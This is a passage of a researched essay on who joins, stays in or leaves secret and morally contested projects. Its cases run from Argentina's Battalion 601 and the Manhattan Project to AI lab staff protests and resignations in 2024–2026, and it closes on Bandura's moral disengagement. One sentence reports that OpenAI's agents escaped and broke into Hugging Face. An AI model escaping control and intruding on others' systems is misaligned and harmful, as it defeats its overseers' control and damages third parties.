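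In an essay about the book, *The Secret Police Playbook*, Scharpf and Gläßel also apply their argument to the United States. They argue that the rapid growth of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) resembles the creation of a second career ladder, and point to signing bonuses of $50,000, shorter training and job losses elsewhere in the government. But they acknowledge that no systematic public data show who is joining, and that many recruits have never worked in law enforcement or the military. Their evidence is a handful of remarks by officials and applicants, so their argument about ICE remains a hypothesis.

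The blogger macdonnchada objects in *Are You Mediocre?* that Battalion 601 was only one part of the repression. The navy ran one of the most notorious detention centers, and the air force, the state intelligence service and several police forces also took part. Within the army, fighting subversion was a central aim that capable officers shared, rather than an unpleasant job for the less able.

The blogger relied on a newspaper summary of the research, but this objection applies to the study itself. It compares the battalion's officers with all other officers, some of whom may have detained or killed people in other units. The results therefore concern who joined one secret organization and do not establish that weak officers were more willing than strong ones to take part in atrocities. Men with neither stalled careers nor strong convictions have also killed civilians, as reservists in some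 Nazi police units did.

The blogger also argues that effective repression requires skilled organizers. This objection is less damaging, because Scharpf and Gläßel don't claim that the battalion lacked such people. Even its weakest graduates had completed several years of officer training, and the placement results suggest that stronger graduates were more common in departments away from the kidnappings.

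### Why leaders accept weaker recruits

A leader who depends on a secret police force may not want the ablest people in it. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model of dictators and their viziers (2011) offers a reason, which is that an able adviser is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, and so knows when betrayal is safe. Suppose loyalty is worth 10 to an adviser, a successful betrayal 15 and a failed one nothing, and half of all plots would succeed. An adviser who can't tell which plots will succeed expects 7.5 from joining one, so he stays loyal, while an adviser who can tell waits for one that will succeed and joins it. A weak ruler with many enemies may therefore prefer a less competent adviser. One of the two researchers called the model a "toy model", unsuited to precise estimates, in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013).

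Scharpf and Gläßel cite other theorists who reach different conclusions. Zakharov expects skilled agents to stay passive when a ruler is in danger, because any successor would also need them. McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers always have a reason to hire skilled guards and should limit the guards' resources instead. Researchers have not tested these theories systematically, because competence, loyalty and the danger of betrayal are all hard to measure. The Argentine findings fit both a leader who prefers weak officers and one who wants strong officers but can't persuade them to join.

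How much weak recruits harm a secret organization depends on its work. Almost any trained officer could join a kidnapping squad, but a team that handles nuclear material or dangerous pathogens needs skilled specialists. Its leaders might still choose a competent specialist whose career has stalled over a more eminent one with other offers. Scharpf and Gläßel expect the preference for weaker recruits to fade where rival agencies compete on performance.

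Specialists who can't find work elsewhere are also easier to control. This helped the regime in Argentina, where agents had to please their superiors to keep their jobs. If an agency tells such staff to ignore a hazard, the same dependence gives them a reason to comply. Scharpf and Gläßel did not study how members of the battalion responded to mistakes or dangers, but they suspect that poorly qualified agents harm more bystanders because they are worse at identifying the regime's enemies.

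Scharpf and Gläßel argue that the threat of prison or dismissal would do little to deter the officers with the worst career prospects, and might even increase their share of the secret police. An officer with a promising career loses more by going to prison than one who was about to lose his job anyway. If so, laws against secret programs might shrink their staff while leaving a higher proportion of people who have few other career options. This implication of the theory is also untested.

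### Financial advisers with records of misconduct

Some employers also take people who have harmed others, which is a separate matter from weak academic results. Research on American financial advisers explains how such people can find work even when most employers punish misconduct.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. The industry's self-regulatory body publishes their employment histories along with disputes, disciplinary actions and other disclosures. To avoid counting unproven complaints, the study treated only six of the 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including settlements with customers, final regulatory actions and dismissals after allegations.

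About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and only 0.6% committed new misconduct in a given year. Among advisers registered at the time who had a record, 38% had offended more than once. If misconduct had struck advisers at random at 0.6% a year, only about 2% would have done so over the 3.6 years that the researchers typically observed them after a first offense:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2.1%

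Chance is a very poor explanation for the repeat offenses. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They were also more likely to do so than colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year.

About half of the advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs by the following year, but 44% of those who do find another job in the industry within a year. Out of every 100 offenders, roughly 72 therefore continue to advise customers, including about 50 who keep their jobs and 22 who find new ones.

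The new employers pay less than the old ones and already employ more people with records of misconduct. Firms that hire more of these people are less likely to dismiss staff for new offenses. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct".

Employers that tolerate misconduct can end up with a high share of offenders without preferring them, because other employers turn offenders away. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 50 of whom have records, and tolerant employers control 100 of the jobs. If the other employers refuse to hire anyone with a record and all 50 find work, those 50 will hold half of the jobs at the tolerant firms. Real firms are much less divided than this. At some of the largest, more than 15% of advisers had records, compared with fewer than 3% at one of the cleanest.

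Advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct at firms whose executives had records of it. That could be because such executives hire similar people, because they set a bad example or because the firm's business encourages misconduct. The comparison between firms doesn't distinguish these explanations, but in each case a new recruit joins an organization whose leaders may be slow to object to misconduct.

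Egan and colleagues think that tolerant firms may survive partly because some customers don't know that the disciplinary records exist or how to interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households than at those serving wealthier or institutional investors. People affected by a secret project are even less able to check who works on it. The project's recruiters, though, may know much more about an applicant than a bank does, since intelligence agencies investigate their staff before giving them access to secrets. That doesn't mean they reject applicants because of what they find.

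### Dismissed police officers

Police work in Florida resembles secret government work more than finance does, because officers use force for the state and their employers must investigate their backgrounds. Grunwald and Rappaport's *The Wandering Officer* (2020) covers 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over 30 years. In an average year, just under 1,100 of the officers working in the state, or about 3%, had been fired by another agency.

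Being fired did make it harder to find work. Recently fired officers returned to Florida law enforcement at half the rate of those who had left voluntarily, and took much longer to do so. Those who returned tended to move to smaller agencies with fewer resources. Most of these disadvantages disappeared for officers who had been fired longer ago.

Rehired officers were more likely to lose their next job than other new hires, both beginners and veterans with clean records. They also received more complaints for violations such as excessive force, sexual misconduct and dishonesty. Grunwald told the Washington Post that they were fired "about twice as often as others" (Linderman, 2020).

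These officers may have been more likely to misbehave, their new employers may have watched them more closely, or they may have moved to agencies where any officer would have got into more trouble. Grunwald and Rappaport doubt that closer supervision or the character of the new agencies explains most of the difference, but they can't rule out either.

Grunwald and Rappaport suggest five reasons why an agency might hire a dismissed officer. It may not know about the dismissal, or may know but not realize how much it matters. It may have no better applicants. It may value an experienced officer who can start quickly and is willing to work in a dangerous area. Or it may not care enough, because someone else pays when the officer causes harm. To test whether agencies lacked better applicants, Grunwald and Rappaport compared the rehired officers with people whom nearby agencies with similar budgets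 had hired at about the same time. The rehired officers were still riskier, so a shortage of better applicants explains at most part of the hiring.

Some of these reasons would apply more strongly to a secret employer. It can't advertise the work openly, so it has fewer applicants to choose from, and outsiders it harms may never find out whom to sue. An employer that checks backgrounds thoroughly is less likely to be unaware of a recruit's past misconduct. A large government agency can also train its own recruits, while a small illegal group may have to take anyone who already has the skills.

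The case of Tom Coleman, which Grunwald and Rappaport describe, shows the danger of giving such a person undercover work. A regional drug task force in Texas hired him after a background check described him as a discipline problem. He then spent months in the small town of Tulia and claimed to have made more than 100 drug purchases that nobody else witnessed or recorded. Police arrested about 50 people in 1999 on his word alone, and most were convicted. His evidence was later discredited, prosecutors charged him with perjury, and the governor pardoned the defendants in 2003. A patrol officer with the same faults would have had partners, supervisors and witnesses who could contradict him.

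### Staffing the CIA's detention program

The detention program that the CIA began after the attacks of September 2001 was secret and morally contested. The agency held suspected terrorists at secret sites abroad and used methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. In December 2014, the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a summary of its long study of the program, based on the agency's own records.

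The committee found that the CIA had given senior roles in detention and interrogation to people with no relevant training or experience. The agency put one junior officer, on his first foreign posting, in charge of a site where a prisoner, Gul Rahman, died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia. The committee also identified officers and contractors whose records, including histories of violence and abuse of others, should have raised doubts about their suitability. It concluded that in nearly all of these cases the agency had known about the problems before assigning the person to the program.

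In its formal reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared and had made serious mistakes in the program's early months, above all at the site where Rahman died. It agreed that some of the people the committee identified should not have taken part. But it maintained that the managers who assigned them had not known much of the damaging information, and it rejected the committee's view that the program was badly run throughout.

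Both accounts could be true, since one part of an agency may hold a file that another part never sees. If the managers knew, they tolerated records that should have disqualified people. If they didn't, they failed much like a police department that hires an officer without reading his file, and secrecy may have made the failure worse by limiting whom they could ask.

The findings don't establish that the program attracted worse people than the rest of the CIA did. The committee worked from documents without interviewing the staff, and its published summary doesn't compare their records with those of officers in other jobs. The agency was also in a hurry and had few experienced interrogators to choose from, so it might have accepted the same recruits even if nobody had refused to take part on moral grounds.

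## What staff are told, and who leaves

People cannot refuse a mission they don't know about. Many secret organizations deliberately keep their staff ignorant through compartmentation, telling each worker only what the task requires.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Recruiters told them little more than that the work would help to win the war. At one Oak Ridge plant, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned dials to keep needles within a set range. They were separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs, but most found this out only when the radio reported the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945.

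Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, knew much more. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded the Army that they needed to discuss their work freely with one another. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber began his lectures for new arrivals by telling them that the aim was to build a bomb. Physicists who understood the aim could refuse to take part. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team, and the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti also declined to work on the bomb.

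Moral aversion could therefore affect which physicists joined, but not which dial operators did. The operators' ignorance may still have made little difference to who worked at Oak Ridge. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, so most operators would probably have taken the job even if they had known its purpose. But Gallup polled people as the war was ending, and someone asked in 1943 to help destroy a city might have hesitated.

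### From entry to discovery

When a project is compartmented, employees face the moral choice when they learn its purpose rather than when they join, and some never learn it. Suppose that 80 of a project's 100 employees would object if they understood its purpose, and that 30% of the objectors who know the truth leave each year, as in the earlier example of compounding filters. If everyone knows, 24 people leave over the project's purpose in the first year. If each employee has only a 10% chance of finding out during that year, eight objectors do so, and two or three of them leave. The other 72 don't know the purpose, so their scruples about it don't affect whether they stay.

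Refusing is also harder at that point. An applicant who dislikes a job only has to turn down an offer. An employee who discovers the purpose after two years may have moved his family, made friends at work and come to rely on the pay, and he has already contributed to the work. If he only suspects the truth, he can't easily check it, because asking about other people's work breaks the rules.

Some employees also have a better chance than others of learning the purpose of their work. Those whose jobs cross several compartments are mostly managers and senior specialists, and leaders who know the purpose can fill these jobs with people they expect to accept it. The staff most likely to object may therefore be the least likely to find out.

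The reasons for an informed choice can also stop applying. Many of the Los Alamos scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany didn't have one, but the work continued, with Japan now the likely target, and nobody asked the scientists whether they still wanted to take part.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining, arguing or organizing (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Managers listen more to critics who might leave. But if the people who care most are the first to leave, the organization loses its most forceful critics.

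Secrecy makes it harder both to object and to leave. An employee who takes his objections to an outsider may be prosecuted for revealing secrets, and even the colleague at the next desk may not be allowed to hear them. Leaving can mean giving up pay or shares he has not yet received. He then has to look for work without being able to publish what he did, describe it at an interview or show it to anyone.

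The table uses invented penalties for an employee who has just learned what the work is for. If he stays silent, his only penalty is moral discomfort. At the open employer, objecting carries a penalty of 5 in lost favor and has a 40% chance of ending the work he dislikes, while leaving carries a penalty of 10. At the secret employer, the penalties are 25 for objecting and 40 for leaving, and objecting succeeds 10% of the time.

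| Employer | Moral discomfort | Cost of silence | Expected cost of objecting | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30 | 30 | 0.6 × 30 + 5 = 23 | 10 |
| Secret | 30 | 30 | 0.9 × 30 + 25 = 52 | 40 |
| Secret | 50 | 50 | 0.9 × 50 + 25 = 70 | 40 |

The employee in the first row leaves. If he had the same scruples at the secret employer, he would stay and keep quiet, because only people as troubled as the employee in the third row leave there. The fact that few people leave a secret project is therefore poor evidence that its staff are at ease with the work. The first row also illustrates Hirschman's point about loyalty. If attachment to his colleagues made leaving harder by 20, objecting would become the easiest option.

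Hirschman also noticed that as an organization gets worse, some people find it harder to leave because they think they are needed to prevent a catastrophe. Several employees of AI laboratories have given similar reasons for staying.

### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, wrote in an essay that Miller (2005) quotes that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, describes his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

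Rotblat stayed at first. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he was very unhappy but couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned toward the end of 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned and went back to England.

Leaving was difficult for Rotblat, even though he had a post waiting in Liverpool. American officials nearly stopped him from going and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to Digital Commonwealth's archive note on an interview with him. A history blog's post, *Rotblat* (2009), quotes him describing a thick dossier, shown to the head of the British team, that accused him of being a spy. Some of his belongings disappeared on the train home.

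*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, and the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* both call him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. That may be true, but secrecy makes it hard to establish. Rotblat first explained his departure in print four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). Someone else could have left for the same reason, given a false one and never corrected it.

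Even so, very few can have left. Robert Wilson, who led a physics division at Los Alamos, said long afterward that it hadn't occurred to him to leave when Germany surrendered. Rotblat thought that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

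Objecting was much more common than leaving. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. That month the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the weapon, and only 15% chose whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular answer, at 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use, which could mean anything from a warning shot to bombing a base.

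If Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience, none of the 70 signatories of Szilard's petition did. Their protest also failed, and the men who ran the project controlled who could hear it and when. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. In Chicago, Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held on to it until Truman could no longer act on it. After the war the Army refused to let Szilard publish it.

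### Google and OpenAI before 2025

Google's staff had far more freedom to talk. In 2017 the company began supplying AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven, but most employees didn't know. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, and many colleagues feared the technology would help pick out people to kill.

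About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees (nearly 5%) signed a letter against the contract in 2018, and about a dozen (slightly more than one in 10,000) resigned. Google announced that it would not seek further work on the project.

Later that year, most employees learned from press reports that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. About 1,400 signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. A handful resigned, and Google later ended the project. In both cases, employees began to leave on moral grounds only after someone disclosed the project.

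In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. After the Vox report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

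Nobody outside the company can know how many people had left with objections and kept quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". AI for Less Suffering lists its four demands:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns
- freedom to criticize in public and to regulators
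- no retaliation against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

### Protest in 2025 and 2026

Military work set off the next round of staff protests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to form a union, partly over the company's defense ties, and that at least five people had quit. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to resist the same demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

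*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the fullest account of protest inside a laboratory. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, describes trying for months to stop Google from accepting terms like those Anthropic had rejected. More than 125 people reacted with a heart to his post in an internal discussion channel. He noted their names, approached them privately and, with a few friends, collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. In a compartmented project he could not have found these people, and looking for them might have been an offense.

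Turner thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing a few people it couldn't replace. The petition was therefore addressed only to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief in Anthropic's favor, but Turner doubts that he used his influence against Google's own deal. Turner also sent DeepMind's chief executive a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which went to senior policy staff and got no further.

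More than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *Google employees ask Sundar Pichai to say no to classified military AI*, a news digest relaying the Washington Post. About six times as many had signed the Maven letter, when the company was less than half the size. On May 1, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, listed Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks.

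#### The letter on pacing AI development

"Pacing the Frontier" was published on July 28, 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them (24%) anonymous.

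Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that compares the signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough because the staff counts come from LinkedIn. The Google figure also appears to be the number of signatories from all of Google divided by DeepMind's staff alone, which would overstate DeepMind's share. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been wary of signing or never seen the letter. Zvi points out that support was also much stronger among senior staff.

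The letter is weak evidence of dissent, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their employers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories also disagreed among themselves. For example, in comments that Zvi collected, one OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favor of stopping, while a colleague thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary.

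Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's. Attraction-selection-attrition theory would predict this of a company that recruits people worried about AI, but the difference would also arise if staff were following their chief executive's example or had absorbed their colleagues' views since joining. A count of signatures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Who left

Far fewer people left than signed. The table lists eight departures in 2026 that the people themselves announced or explained in public.

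| Month | Person | Employer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | None specified |
| February | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Plans for advertising in ChatGPT |
| March | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | A Pentagon deal announced before its limits were clear |
| June | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Google's Pentagon deal |
| September | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | A reckless race to build superintelligence |
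| October | David Robinson | OpenAI | Too little care about AI's risks |
| October | Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | Inadequate oversight of military AI |
| October | Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind | The Pentagon deal, and doubt that Google's technology benefits society |

Eight people are about 0.03% of the 26,259 employees in the LinkedIn count, compared with the 4.2% who signed the letter. The true number who left over safety or military work is certainly higher. The BBC reported that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to, but gave no total, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If one employee in ten leaves these companies in an ordinary year, that would be more than 2,600 people, nearly all of whom give no public reason.

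Press lists of "safety resignations" also group together people who left for different reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, but notes that he didn't say why he was leaving. He wrote only that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Hitzig objected that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate users. DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) about delayed models and other departures as well as the dispute over defense contracts, so some people probably had several reasons for leaving.

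Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, wrote that military AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", as NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports. Robinson announced and explained his departure in *The Atlantic* in early October, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. LampLighter's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he thought OpenAI was not showing "the level of care" that AI needs.

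Three of the eight, Coxon, Liguori and Kirsch, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". The other thousand or more signatories may include people who left quietly, but signing evidently did not mean that someone was about to resign. Liguori had already been on leave since Google signed its Pentagon agreement, before the letter existed.

Leaving cost some of them money. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to NDTV. Finding other work was probably less of a problem, because skilled AI researchers are in great demand and rival employers already understand what they do. A nuclear weapons designer who quit in 1944 had few such openings. If so few people leave when leaving is this easy, even fewer would probably leave a covert AI project.

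### The staff who remained

No one has measured how cautious an AI laboratory's staff were before and after a wave of departures, but a few resignations probably make little difference to a whole company. If ten of Anthropic's 546 signatories had left and nobody had replaced them, the signatories' share of its staff would have fallen from 9.8% to 9.6%.

The effect on a single team can be much larger. Suppose that 10 of the 40 people who check a model before release would be willing to hold it back. If four of them resign and aren't replaced, the share of the team willing to do so drops from 25% to 17%, and those who remain may also have lost their leader. Sharma, Turner and Robinson all worked on safety, as did several of the people who left OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had jointly led its research on controlling highly capable AI. The teams may have changed very little if their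 employers hired equally cautious replacements, but there is no public information on whether they did.

Cautious staff can also move from one company to another. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and Leike joined it after resigning from OpenAI and is among its signatories on the July list. Such departures may have made OpenAI's staff less cautious and Anthropic's more cautious, without changing the industry average.

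In at least one case, a departure led others to speak up. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed parts of Coxon's warning, and Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Anthropic therefore still had critics on its staff. Both men kept their jobs, but they may not have been able to change inside the company what they criticized in public.

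### Whether employers changed course

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit, have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. Google's retreat from Maven and OpenAI's from its exit agreements support this claim. But journalists, customers and politicians were usually pressing for the same thing at the same time, so the staff's effect is hard to isolate.

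OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement of its Pentagon deal (The Indian Express, *‘About principle, not people’*). He also said that OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans (TAG24, *OpenAI senior robotics executive denounces Pentagon deal in resignation post*). Both outlets describe this as a response to criticism of the deal, which came from ChatGPT users as well as staff, and neither attributes it to Kalinowski's resignation.

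OpenAI has since written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its defense business has still kept growing. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, describes Dan Driscoll's appointment as part of a shift of resources toward defense. Critics like Kalinowski, who wanted clearer limits on the work, may have got some of what they asked for, but anyone who wanted OpenAI to stay out of military work did not.

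Outsiders still have trouble judging such limits. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had wanted AI with "minimal refusal rates", but the public learned this only after The Intercept sued for records. Employees who have not seen a contract may know little more than the public.

The pauses in AI training during the summer of 2026 are also weak evidence that protest works. Altman said OpenAI had to pause training because its own agents escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was already talking about the pause within two days of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" being published, so the letter is unlikely to have caused it. By the end of August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly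 more powerful than any it had released.

Coxon's resignation attracted more attention than most. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public interest in AI risk surged in the following days, and grew further when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the idea of pacing development in July, and the hacking incidents had given them other reasons to raise it again. Coxon's departure may have affected the timing of their statements more than the content.

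Google has made the fewest visible concessions. EconoTimes reports that the company told the BBC it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), Google also says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding. In a shorter version of his essay, posted as TurnTrout, he points out that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and later helped write the announcement that removed the weapons ban from Google's principles.

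Turner told the people who had made that pledge that they could honestly explain themselves, renounce it or quit. Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner welcomed this as consistent with the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connected Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal.

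## Moral disengagement: brought in by recruits or learned inside

People who stay in an organization that does harm often keep the moral standards they arrived with. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off self-condemnation while doing harm. Moral disengagement differs from low moral aversion, though colleagues might not be able to tell which one they are seeing. A person who disengages would find the act repugnant if he described it to himself honestly, while a person with little aversion to it has no guilt to switch off.

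Some recruits may arrive with a habit of excusing their own wrongdoing, and others may learn it after they join. There is evidence for both, but most of the famous studies can't show how much each contributes.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways of disengaging. The examples below are set at an invented chemical plant whose staff empty toxic solvent into a river.

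| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | The plant supports 300 families |
| Euphemistic labeling | A mild name hides what the act is | Staff call the dumping "dilution" |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the act look acceptable | A rival plant dumps ten times as much |
| Displacement of responsibility | The responsibility lies with whoever gave the order | The site manager told them to do it |
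| Diffusion of responsibility | Many people each do a small part | One worker fills the tank, another drives it to the river and a third opens the valve |
| Disregarding or distorting the consequences | People ignore the harm or play it down | Nobody tests the water downstream |
| Dehumanization | The victims count for less than other people | Staff call the villagers "river rats" |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | Anyone who drinks from a river should know better |

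Bandura thinks the first three are most powerful in combination, because someone who believes that the harm serves a good cause can take pride in doing it well. He also notes that workers who disowned all responsibility would be unreliable, since they would stop whenever no superior was present. The best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the people they hurt. Their superiors rarely accept responsibility openly either. They encourage harmful conduct indirectly and avoid asking questions that might have incriminating answers.

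Secrecy probably makes several of these mechanisms easier to use. Compartmentation divides a project into tasks that look harmless on their own, and workers usually don't see the people the project harms. A dial operator at Oak Ridge who didn't know she was helping to make a bomb had nothing to justify to herself. But some people choose not to know. Bandura describes Terpil, an American arms dealer who had worked for the CIA. He supplied despots with weapons and assassination equipment, and said he never wanted to learn what they did with them.

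According to Bandura, disengagement develops gradually, as people repeat acts that at first cause them only mild discomfort. He cites a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by strapping the condemned person's legs to the gas chamber chair. The guard used to think about it after he got home, but in the end it was "just another job". The guard's account fits learning at work, but a guard who could not get used to executions would probably have asked for other duties long before then.

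### Disengagement as a personal trait

People also differ in how readily they disengage. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) measured this in Italian schoolchildren with a questionnaire of 32 statements, four for each mechanism. One statement was that children who get mistreated usually deserve it.

*Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure of moral disengagement for adults. Its shortest version has eight statements, one for each mechanism, such as the claim that taking credit for someone else's ideas is no big deal. The researchers then ran four studies in laboratories and workplaces. People who agreed more with the statements reported more unethical behavior themselves, and were more likely to choose fraud and to make self-serving decisions at work. Their supervisors and coworkers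 also reported more misconduct by them. The scores improved predictions of unethical behavior even after the researchers accounted for other traits already linked to it.

The reports from supervisors and coworkers are particularly useful because they avoid a problem with self-reports. Someone who freely admits to making excuses may also freely admit to misconduct, which would create a correlation between their two sets of answers.

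A moral disengagement score that predicts misconduct doesn't show where the tendency came from. If the invented chemical plant gave its staff the questionnaire, a worker who had opened the valve for ten years might agree that nobody should blame people for following orders. He could have believed this before he was hired or come to believe it on the job.

### Prison staff and executions

Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed staff at penitentiaries in three Southern US states. They compared execution teams, support teams that comfort the condemned inmate and the families, and guards who had no part in the process. Members of the execution teams showed the most moral disengagement. They offered more moral, social and economic justifications, and were more willing to deny personal responsibility and dehumanize the condemned. The support teams rejected this reasoning, as did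 the uninvolved guards, though less firmly.

These results fit Bandura's theory that killing someone makes people look for justifications. We would also expect them if the guards' opinions never changed and the team was made up of those untroubled by executions, either because only they volunteered or because the warden picked them. As with the officers of Argentina's Battalion 601, we know who served but not who asked to.

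The difference between the support teams and the uninvolved guards is just as ambiguous. Comforting a condemned man's mother may make it harder to think of him as less than human, or people who already sympathized with the families may have asked for that job. A single survey, taken after everyone has settled into a role, can't separate these possibilities. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo would have needed answers from each person before the first execution, and from people who had since left the teams.

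### Who answers a notice about prison life

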